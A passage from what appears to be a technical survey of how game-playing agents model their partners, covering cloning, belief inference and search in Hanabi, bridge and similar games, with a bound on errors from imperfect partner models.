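Recent methods often train a network to summarise a teammate's past behavior in a form the agent's policy can use, instead of relying on an explicit library. *JaxAHT* (2026) compares two such methods with other ways of training agents for unfamiliar teammates in a foraging game, a cooking game and Hanabi, where the partners include the 2017 rule lists. No method is consistently best, and modelling the teammate helps mainly when teammates take on distinct roles. The right move then depends heavily on the teammate, whereas most of the rule lists in the Mixed track called for much the same hints.

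## Can a partner model be learned from records of play and then used for planning?

In the pursuit domain, an agent that planned by search learned useful models of past teammates by observing their moves. This approach, called behavioural cloning, trains a network or other model to predict a player's actions from records of its play. It requires no access to the player's program.

### Copying a player from its moves

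Each record pairs what the player had observed, $\tau_k$, with the action it then took, $a_k$. The network turns $\tau_k$ into a probability for every action, and training adjusts its weights $\theta$ to lower the cross-entropy loss

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_k \log \pi_\theta(a_k \mid \tau_k).$$

A record adds 0.11 to the loss if the network gave the recorded action a probability of 90%, but 4.6 if it gave 1%, so the loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

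The loss also trains the network to match how often the partner chooses each move. Suppose Cautious has reached its last rule and discards one of its five cards at random. A network that assigns each card a probability of 20% has an average loss of 1.61 per discard. A network that assigns 96% to the first card and 1% to each of the others has an average loss of 3.69.

The records can come from programs or people. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022) trained a clone on 208,974 games from the website Board Game Arena, and *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) used nearly 148,000 games from hanab.live.

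During planning, the trained network replaces the rule list as the partner model. This makes it practical to model a partner that also plans by search. Each of Czechowski and Oliehoek's cleaning robots runs 20,000 simulations per decision, but a small network trained to imitate the robot can predict its action in a single pass.

### One robot learns at a time

Czechowski and Oliehoek use cloning to improve a whole team. Their method, ABC (Alternate maximization with Behavioural Cloning), works in rounds called generations:

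1. At the start, every robot plans with MCTS and predicts its teammates with a hand-written rule: go to the place with the most litter relative to its distance.
2. The team plays a batch of games, and the program records each state and what each robot did in it.
3. The program trains a new network to copy each robot.
4. One robot puts the new networks into its simulator. The others keep the models they had.
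5. The team plays another batch, and the next robot takes its turn to update.

The input to each network is a stack of grids the size of the map. One grid holds the amount of litter at each position, another holds the time step, and each robot has a grid marking its position. The five outputs are probabilities for moving in the four directions and for cleaning. With two robots, a generation had 320 games of ten steps, so the program had 3,200 decisions per robot to learn from.

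When robot 1 updates in a two-robot team, robot 2 plays as before because its own simulator hasn't changed. If the copies are perfect and the search finds a best response, the team's expected score can't fall, because robot 1 could have kept its old policy. The score can't rise forever because the number of deterministic policies is finite. The process ends at a Nash equilibrium, where neither robot can raise the score by changing its policy alone.

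This works even though robot 1's model of robot 2 becomes wrong once robot 2 adapts to robot 1. The score doesn't fall, because robot 2 has adapted to what robot 1 actually does, including any mistakes robot 1 makes because its model is out of date.

The guarantee fails if both robots update at the same time. Suppose there are two piles of litter, one on the left and one on the right, and the team scores 2 if the robots go to different piles and 1 if they go to the same one. Both start by going left. If both learn from the records, each predicts that the other will go left again, so both go right. The next records show both going right, so both go left again, and the team scores 1 every time. If only robot 1 updates, it goes right while robot 2 stays on the left, and the team scores 2 from then on.

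### What the robots gained

In the simplest test, two robots had ten steps to clean up eight pieces of litter on a 6×4 map. With the hand-written models, they averaged about 5.5 pieces because each robot assumed that the other would deal with the piles of two, so both went for the single pieces. After one generation, one robot had learned where the other went, and the average rose to about 7.9 and stayed there in later generations.

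Four robots starting in the middle of a 7×7 map had a similar problem. At first they all headed for the biggest piles. Once they learned to spread out, their scores were nearly optimal.

These are large gains, but Czechowski and Oliehoek chose maps on which they expected the hand-written models to do badly. They say those models are already close to optimal on more ordinary maps. Each robot's simulator also gave it a bonus of 0.7 for cleaning something itself, so the robots were not all maximising the same score, and the proof doesn't strictly cover the experiment.

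The results were less reliable when new litter appeared at random. The team improved over the first three generations, but further generations sometimes made play worse, so the reported experiments stop at three. Czechowski and Oliehoek blame imperfect learning in such a random environment. (Copying errors can also grow during a game, as one wrong prediction leads to positions that the records don't cover.)

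ABC does not check whether an update has helped. A cautious version would play test games after each update and go back to the old models if the score had dropped.

### When the partner sees something else

In the cleaning task, every robot can see all the litter and all the other robots, so a network can predict a teammate's action from the state of the floor. Czechowski and Oliehoek leave hidden information to future work.

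In Hanabi, the clone has to take the partner's observation history as its input. There are two ways to get this wrong, and the red 2 shows both:

- **The network sees too much.** Suppose its input includes the partner's own cards. Most cards that competent partners play are playable, so the network can learn to predict plays from the cards themselves, which brings back the leak in ordinary IS-MCTS.
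- **The network sees too little.** Suppose its input leaves out past hints, and partners in the records had received the hint in 30% of such positions and played the card only then. The network will predict a 30% chance of a play whether or not the searcher gives the hint, so the search will find the hint worthless.

The same one-at-a-time scheme can work when information is hidden, provided the planner keeps track of what each partner has seen. You, Thomas and colleagues (2023), in *Monte-Carlo Search for an Equilibrium in Dec-POMDPs*, again model partners as automata, as in their 2021 method, here with at most 50 internal states each. A simulated step for the planning agent goes like this:

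1. Read each partner's action from its current internal state.
2. Give all the agents' actions to the simulator, which returns a new state of the world, a reward and a separate observation for each agent.
3. Use each partner's own observation to move it to its next internal state.

The planner therefore has to track the partners' internal states as well as the state of the world. It never observes these internal states during real play, so it has to maintain a belief about them. Unlike ABC, this method keeps a new policy only if the team scores better with it in a million test simulations.

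The score then rises with each accepted update, but the team can still stop improving well below the best known score. In Decentralized Tiger, where two agents listen for a tiger behind one of two doors, the best of 20 runs scored 13.44, just short of the best known score of 13.45, but the average was −2.33. On four other test problems, the average run came much closer to the best known score.

You et al. didn't need cloning, because their planner had each partner's automaton. *Decentralized Monte Carlo Tree Search for Partially Observable Multi-agent Pathfinding* (Skrynnik, Andreychuk et al., 2023) studies agents that see one another only at close range. Each agent reconstructs a planning problem from its own observations and searches that, so it need not model everything out of sight.

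### A cloned partner in bridge

The bidding phase of bridge tests cloning with hidden cards. Two partners use their bids partly to tell each other what they hold, while another pair bids against them. In *Human-Agent Cooperation in Bridge Bidding*, Lockhart, Burch and colleagues (2020) trained a network on a million recorded deals to imitate WBridge5, a program that had won the computer world championship six times. The network's input was the bidder's own 13 cards and the complete history of bids, the same information the real bidder had. On new deals, it predicted 93.9% of WBridge5's actions.

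Lockhart and colleagues then used the clone as the partner model in a search. For each decision, the program sampled deals that were plausible given the bids so far, tried up to four bids in each deal, and used networks to finish the auction. It trained its own policy to imitate the results of the search, then searched again with the improved policy. One agent kept the clone of WBridge5 as its partner model throughout, while another used its own latest policy to model its partner.

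The scores below are in international match points (IMPs) per deal, relative to WBridge5. When the partner is WBridge5, they show how much better the agent is as a partner than another copy of WBridge5. When the partner is a copy of the agent, they compare the pair with a pair of WBridge5s. Standard errors are 0.05 to 0.07.

| Partner model in training | Actual partner | Network alone | With search during play |
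|---|---|---|---|
| Clone of WBridge5 | WBridge5 | +0.28 | +0.48 |
| Clone of WBridge5 | Copy of the agent | +0.36 | +0.56 |
| The agent's own policy | WBridge5 | +0.11 | +0.12 |
| The agent's own policy | Copy of the agent | +0.57 | +0.85 |

With WBridge5 as the partner, search added 0.20 IMPs for the agent that used a clone of WBridge5 as its partner model, and almost nothing for the agent that modelled its partner as a copy of itself. Search added 0.28 IMPs for the second agent when its partner was a copy of itself, so its search wasn't generally weak. This is good evidence that a cloned model can make search useful in a game with hidden cards. But imitation alone wasn't enough, since a clone with no further training was a slightly worse partner than WBridge5 itself, at −0.12 IMPs.

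Another benefit of the fixed clone is that the agent learns to avoid bids with new private meanings. The simulated partner doesn't respond to those meanings, so the pair scores badly when the agent tries such a bid.

Search can also exploit flaws in a clone. When Lockhart and colleagues used the clone to model the opponents, the resulting policies did well against the clone but not against WBridge5. They concluded that the search was exploiting mistakes that WBridge5 didn't make, and modeled the opponents with the agent's current policy instead.

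The method also needs records in which everyone uses the same conventions. Suppose half the players in a set of Hanabi records treat a particular hint as "play this card" and the other half treat it as "save this card". Unless a player's earlier moves reveal which meaning they use, the clone will give a 50% chance that they play the card, which matches the average across the records but not the behavior of any individual player.

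### Guessing what the other player wants

Even with a good clone of its partner, a searcher still has to guess what the partner can see. In *Search-Improved Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning in General and Negotiation Games* (2023), Li, Lanctot and colleagues trained a network to make such guesses and tested it in Deal or No Deal, where two players divide five to seven items (books, hats and basketballs). Each player's private values for the items add up to 10 points. The players take turns making offers, and both get nothing if they haven't agreed after ten turns. Each player keeps its own points, so this isn't a team game, but both have a reason to reach a deal.

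The full paper, *Combining Tree-Search, Generative Models, and Nash Bargaining Concepts in Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning* (2023), explains how the search combines this network with a library of policies that the program has already trained:

1. The network takes the searcher's own values and the offers so far, and produces a guess at the other player's values.
2. Given this guess, the program uses Bayes' rule to work out how likely each policy in the library is, and draws one.
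3. The simulation uses that policy for the other player's moves, while IS-MCTS chooses the searcher's.

The guess about a player's values has to come first because the same offer can imply different policies depending on those values. Demanding all the hats may be reasonable for a player who values hats highly, but it may be a sign of a very aggressive policy in one who doesn't.

The network learned from training games, where the program could look up the other player's real values. At first it was about as useful as guessing the values at random. With more data, it worked about as well as sampling from the exact probabilities, and even about as well as cheating by using the real values. Against the strongest of three test opponents, an agent trained without search did worse than the agents that used search, even after 20,000 games.

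Li and colleagues also had 129 people play 547 games with five of their agents. The agent they had selected for fairness had the highest combined score of the five. People averaged 7.39 points with it and the agent averaged 5.98, or 6.69 per player, compared with 6.93 when people played each other. The agent with the lowest combined score averaged 5.30 per player, and both used search. The agents differed in what their searches maximised and how they were trained, so these games don't show how much the learned guesses contributed.

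### Predicting a partner without searching

A program can also use predictions about its partner without simulating anything. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (Yang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) presents one such method, PIP. The main test is a cooking game in which each player sees only a 7×7 window around itself, so the partner is often out of view.

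PIP's policy contains a network that predicts the partner's location, next few actions and longer-term habits. The network passes a summary of these predictions to the part of the policy that chooses actions. The simulator supplies the partner's real positions and actions as the correct answers during training, but the policy uses only its own observations during play.

On an open map with 12 unfamiliar partners, the full method scored 249.0. Yang and colleagues also trained versions with some of the predictions removed:

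| Predictions in the policy | Score |
|---|---|
| Actions and location | 249.0 |
| Location only | 213.2 |
| Actions only | 211.0 |
| Neither | 181.6 |

Another test replaced the summary of the trained policy's predictions with zeros. The score fell, especially with the partners that were out of view most often. The policy's choice of actions changed little while the partner was visible and more after it had disappeared. This fits the idea that the predictions fill in for missing observations. However, the policy had never trained with zeros there, so the unfamiliar input may have caused some of the drop, and the versions trained without predictions are fairer evidence.

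Training a network to predict its partner is not enough by itself to make it play well. When Yang and colleagues added prediction tasks similar to PIP's to an older method, its score fell from 163.3 to 88.7. The two designs predicted somewhat different things, but the older method also used the same part of the network to predict and to choose actions, while PIP uses separate parts.

PIP acts much faster than a searcher, taking about two milliseconds to choose actions for a batch of 64 games. But it predicts only what the partner will probably do given the game so far, whereas a searcher uses its partner model to predict how the partner would respond to each move the searcher might make. The value of a hint depends on how those responses compare. PIP's predictions don't include that comparison, although PIP can learn from rewards which of its actions tend to influence partners.

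## What does a partner's action reveal about cards the searcher cannot see?

A searcher can also use its partner model to learn about hidden cards from the partner's past moves. If a partner usually gives a certain hint when the searcher's card is playable and rarely gives it otherwise, the hint suggests that the card is playable.

### A hint with no literal content

Suppose the searcher knows that one of its cards is red, and counting the cards it can't see gives a 30% chance that the card is playable. Its partner now points out the same red card again. Taken literally, the second hint adds nothing. But according to the partner model, the partner repeats the hint 80% of the time if the card is playable and 10% of the time if it isn't. Bayes' rule gives

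$$P(\text{playable} \mid \text{hint}) = \frac{0.3 \times 0.8}{0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.1} = \frac{0.24}{0.31} \approx 0.77.$$

If the partner had done something else, the chance would have fallen to 0.06/0.69, or about 9%. The action is evidence because one of the two hint probabilities is eight times the other. A partner that gave the hint 80% of the time whatever the card was would reveal nothing about it.

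The same calculation works for whole hands. Write $B(h)$ for the searcher's belief that it holds hand $h$, and $\tau_j(h)$ for what partner $j$ would have seen in that case. After the partner makes move $b$, the new belief is

$$B'(h) \propto B(h)\,\pi_j(b \mid \tau_j(h)).$$

A search that deals the hidden cards uniformly leaves out the last factor. In the example, it would deal the searcher a playable card in about 300 of 1,000 simulations instead of 774, so it would badly undervalue playing the card. Predictor IS-MCTS had this fault in 2017. It dealt only hands that fit the hints, but it ignored how likely its partners were to give those hints for each possible hand, even though it had copies of their programs.

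A search program can play well even if it samples hidden states uniformly. Obscuro, the first superhuman program for Fog of War chess, where players see only part of the board, samples possible positions this way. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) suggests that sampling from a model of the opponent's behavior could make it stronger.

In Hanabi, this kind of inference can let a player identify a card in their own hand that they have had no hint about. In the finesse, player A tells player C about a 2 that C can't play yet, because the 1 of that colour isn't on its stack. Player B wonders why A would do this, concludes that B must be holding the missing 1, and plays it. B has to know A's strategy for this to work, and A has to know that B knows it. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies* (2025) uses the finesse to illustrate why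 such higher-order knowledge matters.

### Searching around a blueprint

Lerer and colleagues built a Hanabi search on this inference and named it SPARTA (Search for Partially Observing Teams of Agents). It needs a blueprint, which is a joint policy that all the players agree on beforehand. In the basic version, one player searches and the others follow the blueprint:

1. The program lists every hand the searcher could hold, with its probability.
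2. After a partner's move, the program works out what the blueprint would have done for each hand on the list. It deletes the hands for which the blueprint would have made a different move.
3. On the searcher's turn, the program draws hands from the list and tries the legal moves with them. After each move, it plays the game to the end with everyone following the blueprint, including the searcher.
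4. The searcher makes the blueprint's move unless another move scores more than 0.05 points better on average.

The second step is the belief update for a deterministic blueprint, where every probability is 0 or 1. The program saves time in the third step by dropping any move that looks clearly worse than the best one after at least 100 rollouts.

Apart from sampling error, this search can't lower the team's expected score. Suppose the searcher searches only on its first turn. The blueprint's own move is one of the candidates, so the best candidate is worth at least as much. If the searcher also searches on its second turn, the same argument shows that it does at least as well as it would by returning to the blueprint after the first. Repeating this for every turn gives the result. With a limited number of rollouts, Lerer and colleagues prove that

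$$V_{\text{search}} - V_{\text{blueprint}} \geq -\frac{2T\Delta|A|}{\sqrt{N}},$$

where $V$ is the expected score, $T$ is the maximum length of the game, $\Delta$ is the range of possible scores, $|A|$ is the number of moves and $N$ is the number of rollouts per decision.

The bound is very loose. For a 60-turn game with 20 moves per turn, a 25-point range and 10,000 rollouts, it allows a loss of 600 points. It is mainly useful for showing that the error disappears as the number of rollouts grows. The test results are more reassuring, since search improved every blueprint that Lerer and colleagues tried. In two-player games, it raised the average score of the hand-written program SmartBot from 22.99 to 24.21, and that of SAD, a network trained by self-play, from 24.08 to 24.53.

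Search also raised the average score of a hat-guessing code like the one Walton-Rivers and colleagues left out of their tests, from 24.20 to 24.83 with three players and from 24.83 to 24.96 with four. This confirms that a searcher can plan with partners who use such a code, even though their hints depend on the searcher's own hidden hand.

The guarantee depends on the partners following the blueprint exactly. If they don't, the searcher may delete its real hand from the list, and its rollouts may predict the wrong replies. The searcher itself can safely depart from the blueprint. A partner may misread its unusual move, but the rollouts include the same misreading, so the search already accounts for any harm it does.

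### When both players search

If two players search independently, each wrongly assumes that the other is following the blueprint. In the repeated-hint example, the partner's search might find other uses for the hint, so that the partner repeats it 80% of the time when the card is playable and 60% of the time when it isn't. The chance that the card is playable is then only 0.24/0.66, or 36%, but the searcher still calculates 77% from the blueprint and may play the card.

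The failure is more obvious when the partner makes a move that the blueprint would never make. Suppose the blueprint is IGGI's rule list, and the partner discards its newest card, about which it knows nothing. IGGI would discard its oldest card instead, whatever hand the searcher held. The program therefore deletes every hand on its list, so every $B'(h)$ is zero and the searcher has no belief to sample from.

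The remedy is to allow for some chance that the partner departs from the blueprint. A simple version assumes the partner picks one of its 20 moves at random 5% of the time. A move that the blueprint never makes then has a probability of 0.25% for every hand, so the belief does not change. Moves that the blueprint does make are still strong evidence, with a ratio of 381 to 1 between hands that fit the move and hands that don't.

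Lerer and colleagues had to add uncertainty to the partner model when they let both players search independently with SmartBot as the blueprint. They also varied how large an expected gain a player needed before departing from it:

| Uncertainty about the partner | No minimum gain | 0.1 points | 0.2 points | 0.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14.41 | 23.62 | 24.18 | 24.02 |
| 10% | 14.22 | 23.48 | 24.12 | 24.01 |
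| 20% | 13.69 | 22.41 | 23.57 | 23.83 |

With no minimum gain, two searchers scored at least eight points less than two players who never searched. A higher minimum recovered most of the lost points, because the players then left the blueprint less often and misled each other less, but no setting beat the 24.21 scored by a single searcher. More uncertainty lowered the score in every column, probably because it weakened correct inferences as well as incorrect ones.

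Both players can search safely if each can reconstruct how the other chose its move. In the second version of SPARTA, the partner repeats the searcher's whole calculation with the same random numbers. Because the partner can't see its own hand, as the searcher could, it has to repeat the calculation for every hand it might hold. When there are too many possible hands, the players wait for later hints to narrow them down.

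With a limit of 10,000 hands, this let SmartBot's players search on 86% of turns instead of 50% and raised the score from 24.21 to 24.48, but it took about 1,200 times as many rollouts. With SAD as the blueprint and a lower limit, the score was 24.61 and 75.5% of games were perfect. That score was the best for two players at the time.

Sokota, Lockhart and colleagues (2021), in *Solving Common-Payoff Games with Approximate Policy Iteration*, study a more general solution. An imaginary coordinator sees only public information and gives each player a rule that assigns a move to everything the player might privately see. Every player can run a copy of the coordinator, so they all know how to interpret one another's moves. A learning method based on this idea found the best joint policy in all six tiny games tested, while none of five conventional methods did so in more than four. But with 20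 moves and ten million possible private views, the coordinator would have $20^{10{,}000{,}000}$ rules to choose from. The paper's algorithm, CAPI, does not scale to Hanabi.

### A network in place of the list

SPARTA's list of hands grows quickly with the number of cards. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Learned Belief Search*, replaced it with a neural network that generates possible hands. They trained the network on games between blueprint players, where the program could look up the real cards. It predicts the searcher's cards one at a time, from oldest to newest, and each prediction takes the earlier ones into account:

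$$P(c_1,\dots,c_n \mid \tau) = \prod_{k=1}^{n} P(c_k \mid c_1,\dots,c_{k-1},\tau).$$

Here $c_k$ is the $k$th card and $\tau$ is everything the searcher has observed. Hu and colleagues compared this method with SPARTA in two-player games, including versions of Hanabi with larger hands. Times are averages for a whole game:

| Cards per hand | Possible hands, at most | Blueprint | SPARTA | Learned Belief Search |
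|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9.8 million | 24.08 | 24.52 in 215 s | 24.48 in 47 s |
| 6 | 244 million | 24.57 | 24.82 in 1,747 s | 24.76 in 42 s |
| 7 | 6.1 billion | 23.67 | Ran out of memory | 24.26 in 58 s |

(The seven-card version had only four hint tokens, since bigger hands make the game easier.)

In the standard game, using the network lowered the score by 0.04 points and cut the time by more than three quarters. Part of the time saving came from ending each rollout after 16 moves and using the blueprint's network to estimate the rest of the score. With full rollouts, Learned Belief Search took 121 seconds and scored slightly less, 24.42. Hu and colleagues suggest that longer rollouts reach positions that were rare in training, where the networks are less reliable.

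The learned belief was much more accurate than one based only on card counts and the literal content of hints, but less accurate than the exact belief, especially late in the game. When the network can't generate enough hands that fit the known facts, the searcher uses the blueprint instead. The network failed completely in about 0.1% of games with full rollouts and 0.008% with shorter ones.

These low failure rates come from games with partners who followed the blueprint. The network was trained on the same kind of games, so it has no good basis for interpreting a partner who plays differently. It will probably still generate hands that fit the literal hints, and the program will have no sign that they are wrong. With an empty list, the program can at least detect that its model has failed. The score fell from 24.48 to 24.34 when both players used Learned Belief Search independently, so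 wrong beliefs still hurt performance.

### Moves that only work together

SPARTA evaluates each move assuming that everyone returns to the blueprint afterwards, so it misses pairs of moves that help only in combination, such as a new kind of hint and a new response to it. There are 20 possible replies in each of about 20 situations, so checking every combination would mean evaluating about $20^{20}$ plans.

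Fickinger, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Online Planning via Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning*, avoid listing these plans by training the blueprint network further during the game. The program samples possible deals from its belief, plays a few moves ahead, and adjusts the network to score better from the current position. It then tests the new policy against the blueprint in 10,000 simulations and adopts it only if it is clearly better. In the multiplayer version, the program uses only public information, so each player could in principle repeat the training. In the experiments, however, the program trained the network once and shared the result with both players.

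Each method had 2,000 two-player games in the standard version of Hanabi and 2,000 in a harder version with only two hint tokens:

| Method | Standard score | Two-token score | Perfect two-token games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | 24.23 | 22.99 | 17.5% |
| SPARTA, one searcher | 24.57 | 23.60 | 25.9% |
| Fine-tuning, one searcher | 24.59 | 23.61 | 27.9% |
| SPARTA, both players | 24.61 | 23.67 | 26.9% |
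| Fine-tuning, both players | 24.62 | 23.76 | 31.0% |

The methods perform almost equally well in the standard game, where the blueprint leaves little room for improvement. In the harder game, joint fine-tuning produced perfect games more often than joint SPARTA, and the difference was nearly three times its standard error. The single-searcher versions differed much less, which is consistent with the gain coming from coordinated departures from the blueprint.

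The fine-tuning methods are slower than SPARTA and used more hardware. Single-agent fine-tuning three moves ahead takes 88 seconds per move and the joint version takes 180 seconds, compared with about four seconds for single-agent SPARTA.

### Inferring what an opponent is hiding

Partners want their moves to be informative, while opponents often want to mislead. *Combining Prediction of Human Decisions with ISMCTS in Imperfect Information Games* (Bitan and Kraus, 2018) studies inference from opponents' actions in the card game Cheat. On most turns, a player places one to four cards face down and claims, truthfully or not, that they have a certain rank. If the opponent challenges the claim, the player picks up the whole pile if it was false, and the challenger picks it up if it was true. The first player to get rid of all their cards wins.

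Their method, Semi-Determinized MCTS, doesn't guess all the hidden cards. It runs separate simulations for a true and a false claim, and then weights the results by a model's estimate of how likely each is. The value of response $a$ is

$$P(\text{true})\,Q_{\text{true}}(a) + P(\text{false})\,Q_{\text{false}}(a).$$

Suppose challenging a claim leads to a win 70% of the time if the claim is false and 40% if it is true, while letting the claim pass leads to a win 50% of the time either way. Challenging is then better whenever the probability that the claim is false is above one third. An agent that assumes every claim is equally likely to be true or false would always challenge, while an agent whose model gives a 20% chance that the claim is false would let it pass.

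Bitan and Kraus trained their model to tell true claims from false ones, using 2,432 claims from games between 60 people. How long a player took to respond was one of the most useful clues. On claims left out of training, the model recognised about three quarters of each kind. Given a random true claim and a random false one, it would rate the true one as more likely to be true 82% of the time.

They then recruited 120 other people and divided them into three groups, each of which played a different agent:

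| Agent's information about claims | Average lead over its human opponent |
|---|---|
| Treats true and false as equally likely | 2.89 cards |
| Uses the trained model | 3.51 cards |
| Sees the real cards, but with accuracy limited to 85% | 4.56 cards |

The agents' win rates rose in the same order, reaching 89%, and the differences were statistically significant. The third agent had an unfair advantage, so its result shows how much a better model would help, but not whether anyone can build one.

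The simulated players in the search tree can all see whether a claim is true, so a bluff can't deceive them and the agent probably undervalues its own bluffs. The agent's model also covers only the opponent's hidden past actions. It doesn't predict when a person will challenge a claim, which Bitan and Kraus left to future work.

An opponent can also exploit a searcher's fixed belief about how the opponent plays. *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) gives an example based on matching pennies. The searcher wins one point if both players choose heads, two if both choose tails, and nothing otherwise. If it believes the opponent plays heads two thirds of the time, either choice is worth two thirds of a point, so always playing heads seems fine. But the opponent can then switch to tails, and the searcher wins nothing.

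Search in adversarial games often uses a "gadget game", which lets the simulated opponent choose at the start between entering the current position and taking a fixed payoff based on the blueprint. This keeps the search from relying on the opponent having played into a bad position. SPARTA doesn't need this protection in Hanabi because a partner has no reason to exploit the searcher's belief. That belief can still be wrong if the partner follows a different strategy from the one SPARTA assumes.

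### Beliefs in newer planners

*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, a group of game-playing programs. The Hanabi version also combines a blueprint, a learned belief network and rollouts. It uses each move's rollout average for one more round of training on the current decision, with a penalty for moving far from the blueprint, rather than simply switching to the move with the highest average.

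Unlike with Learned Belief Search, the team's score rises as more players search. The penalty probably helps, because it keeps each player's moves close to what the other players' belief networks expect. The scores with all players searching are close to the maximum of 25, though SPARTA with the hat-guessing code still scores higher in large teams:

| Players | Ataraxos, everyone searching | Hat-guessing code, one SPARTA searcher |
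|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.65 | 22.78 |
| 3 | 24.86 | 24.83 |
| 4 | 24.85 | 24.96 |
| 5 | 24.41 | 24.94 |

Sokota and colleagues report a new state of the art for every team size, but their comparison leaves out the hat-guessing code. For two players, it also leaves out the score of 24.66 that Hu and colleagues reached in 2021 by running SPARTA on a larger blueprint network. The difference between that score and Ataraxos's 24.65 is within the margin of error.

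The same design produced the first superhuman program for Stratego, a board game where players can't see the types of each other's pieces. Its Elo rating was 2095 without search, 2148 when the search used a belief that ignored the opponent's strategy, and 2218 when it used the belief network. The 95% confidence intervals of the last two ratings overlap, so the belief network probably helped, though this isn't certain. Removing the penalty for departing from the blueprint had a much bigger effect, lowering the rating to 1733. Sokota and colleagues explain that the search then exploited quirks of its own network that other opponents didn't share.

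Other recent work adds information about hidden states to the networks themselves. *SkyNet* (Haile, 2026) trains an agent for the card game Skyjo to predict the winner and the final ranking as well as choose moves. At its best, the agent won 75.3% of 1,000 games against the same kind of agent without these extra predictions. Haile calls the agent "belief-aware", but it never estimates the hidden cards explicitly, so the result provides little evidence about inference from other players' actions.

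*Belief Embedding Tree Search* (Solinas, Haluška and colleagues, 2026) puts a learned belief at every node of the search tree. It compresses each belief into a list of numbers, from which a network can generate fresh states for each update. Many other planners represent a belief by a sample of possible states. They discard states that don't fit new observations and copy the ones that do, so after many updates the sample may contain only a few distinct states.

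The compressed belief also has to record how hidden facts depend on one another. In Hanabi, a searcher might know that exactly one of two cards is playable, or that either both are playable or neither is. Each card has a 50% chance of being playable in both cases, but if the first card turns out to be playable, the second is unplayable in one case and playable in the other.

The method did best on problems with many hidden facts. With 20 rocks of unknown quality to explore, it scored 14.97, while the next-best planner scored 11.30. When the only hidden fact was a position along a line, a simpler planner did slightly better, scoring 14.43 to the method's 13.01 in the larger of two tests. All these problems have a single agent. Solinas and colleagues write that in games, the players' policies would enter the belief update in the same way as the rules of the environment. An error in the partner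 model could then distort beliefs throughout the tree, including those the searcher uses to choose its own future moves.

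## How wrong can a plan go when the partner follows rules the model has missed?

A model of a partner can match everything the partner has done so far and still mispredict the partner's next move. How much harm this does depends on what the model has missed and whether the searcher's plan relies on the wrong prediction.

### What a model can miss

Missing some information does not harm a searcher's plan. The 2017 searcher had no access to its partners' random seeds, but a model that gives each random choice the right probability already describes the partners' policies completely.

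A partner's private memory is harder to deal with. Suppose the searcher misread a colour hint in a game last week, and its partner has given it only rank hints since. If the searcher has no record of that game, nothing it can see in the current game explains the habit.

Other rules stay hidden until something triggers them. The Hanabi agent Piers gives hints about useless cards only when the team has fewer than four information tokens, according to Canaan and colleagues (2020) in *Evaluating the Rainbow DQN Agent in Hanabi with Unseen Partners*. Its rule for gambling on an uncertain card in the last round also stays hidden for most of the game.

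The same hint can mean different things under different conventions. Bard and colleagues found that one of their trained agents used colour hints to signal that its partner's fourth card was probably safe to discard. Another agent used the choice of colour to show its partner which card to play.

A partner may also search. FireFlower, a hand-written Hanabi program, considers each of its possible moves and the replies its partner might make, then picks the move with the best expected result. FireFlower's choice therefore depends on its model of the searcher, which the searcher would also have to model.

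Finally, a partner may adapt to the searcher. It might act on every hint that picks out a single card until one loses the team a life, and ignore such hints after that. This change would not appear in records of games where these hints were always sound, and the searcher's own hint would cause it.

Walton-Rivers and colleagues give three reasons why a searcher might have no model of its partner. The partner's reasoning may be opaque, as a human player's is. The searcher may not know who its partner is, as when it meets a bot over a network. Or it may know exactly how the partner decides but lack the time to simulate it, as when the partner uses MCTS.

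A published list of rules can leave gaps. Canaan and colleagues tried to copy the 2017 agents exactly in another programming language. Each agent takes only a few sentences to describe, but the details vary. Some rules break ties between hints at random, for example, while others prefer colours to ranks. Most of the copies scored within a point of the originals in self-play, but the copy of the van den Bergh rules differed by more than two points.

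### A bound on the damage

We can bound the harm a wrong model can do. Let $p$ be a fixed plan, which gives the searcher's move after every history. Suppose the searcher follows $p$ in two games with the same shuffled deck, one with the real partner and one with the model. Suppose also that, as long as the two games have been identical, the chance that the model and the partner differ on the partner's next move is at most $e$.

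If the partner makes $n$ moves, the two games stay identical throughout with probability at least $(1-e)^n$, and then the scores are equal. Otherwise they differ by at most 25 points. So the model misjudges the plan's average score by at most

$$|V_{\text{model}}(p) - V_{\text{real}}(p)| \le B = 25\bigl(1-(1-e)^n\bigr).$$

The search compares many plans and picks the one that looks best, $\hat p$. The plan that really is best, $p^*$, may look worse than it is by up to $B$, and $\hat p$ may look better than it is by up to $B$. This gives

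$$V_{\text{real}}(p^*) - B \le V_{\text{model}}(p^*) \le V_{\text{model}}(\hat p) \le V_{\text{real}}(\hat p) + B,$$

so the searcher loses at most $2B$ by trusting the model. For a game with 30 partner moves, the numbers are:

| Chance of a mismatch per move, $e$ | Chance of any mismatch in the game | Most the searcher can lose, $2B$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 45% | 22.7 points |
| 0.5% | 14% | 7.0 points |
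| 0.1% | 3% | 1.5 points |

Even when the model is right 98% of the time, the bound guarantees almost nothing, because the whole game is worth only 25 points. The bound guarantees a loss of at most one point only if the model is wrong no more than about once in 1,500 moves.

The bound is pessimistic because it assumes that any mismatch could lose the team its entire score. If a partner discards a different useless card from the one the model predicted, the team loses nothing. If the first mismatch and its consequences change the average score by at most 2 points, then 2 replaces 25 in the formula, and the searcher loses at most 1.8 points even with $e$ at 2%. But the searcher can't verify that its model's mistakes are this mild without the rules the model has missed. Under the published rules, a single misread hint can lose the team its last life and reduce its score to zero.

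### Why searching makes errors worse

The bound applies only if $e$ holds for every plan the search compares. Accuracy on past games doesn't establish this, because the searcher may choose moves that nobody made in those games.

Suppose the searcher models its partner as IGGI, but the partner is Piers. The blue stack has a 1 on it and the other stacks are empty. The partner holds another blue 1, which is now useless. The searcher is trying to show the partner that it can discard this card, which takes one hint about colour and one about rank.

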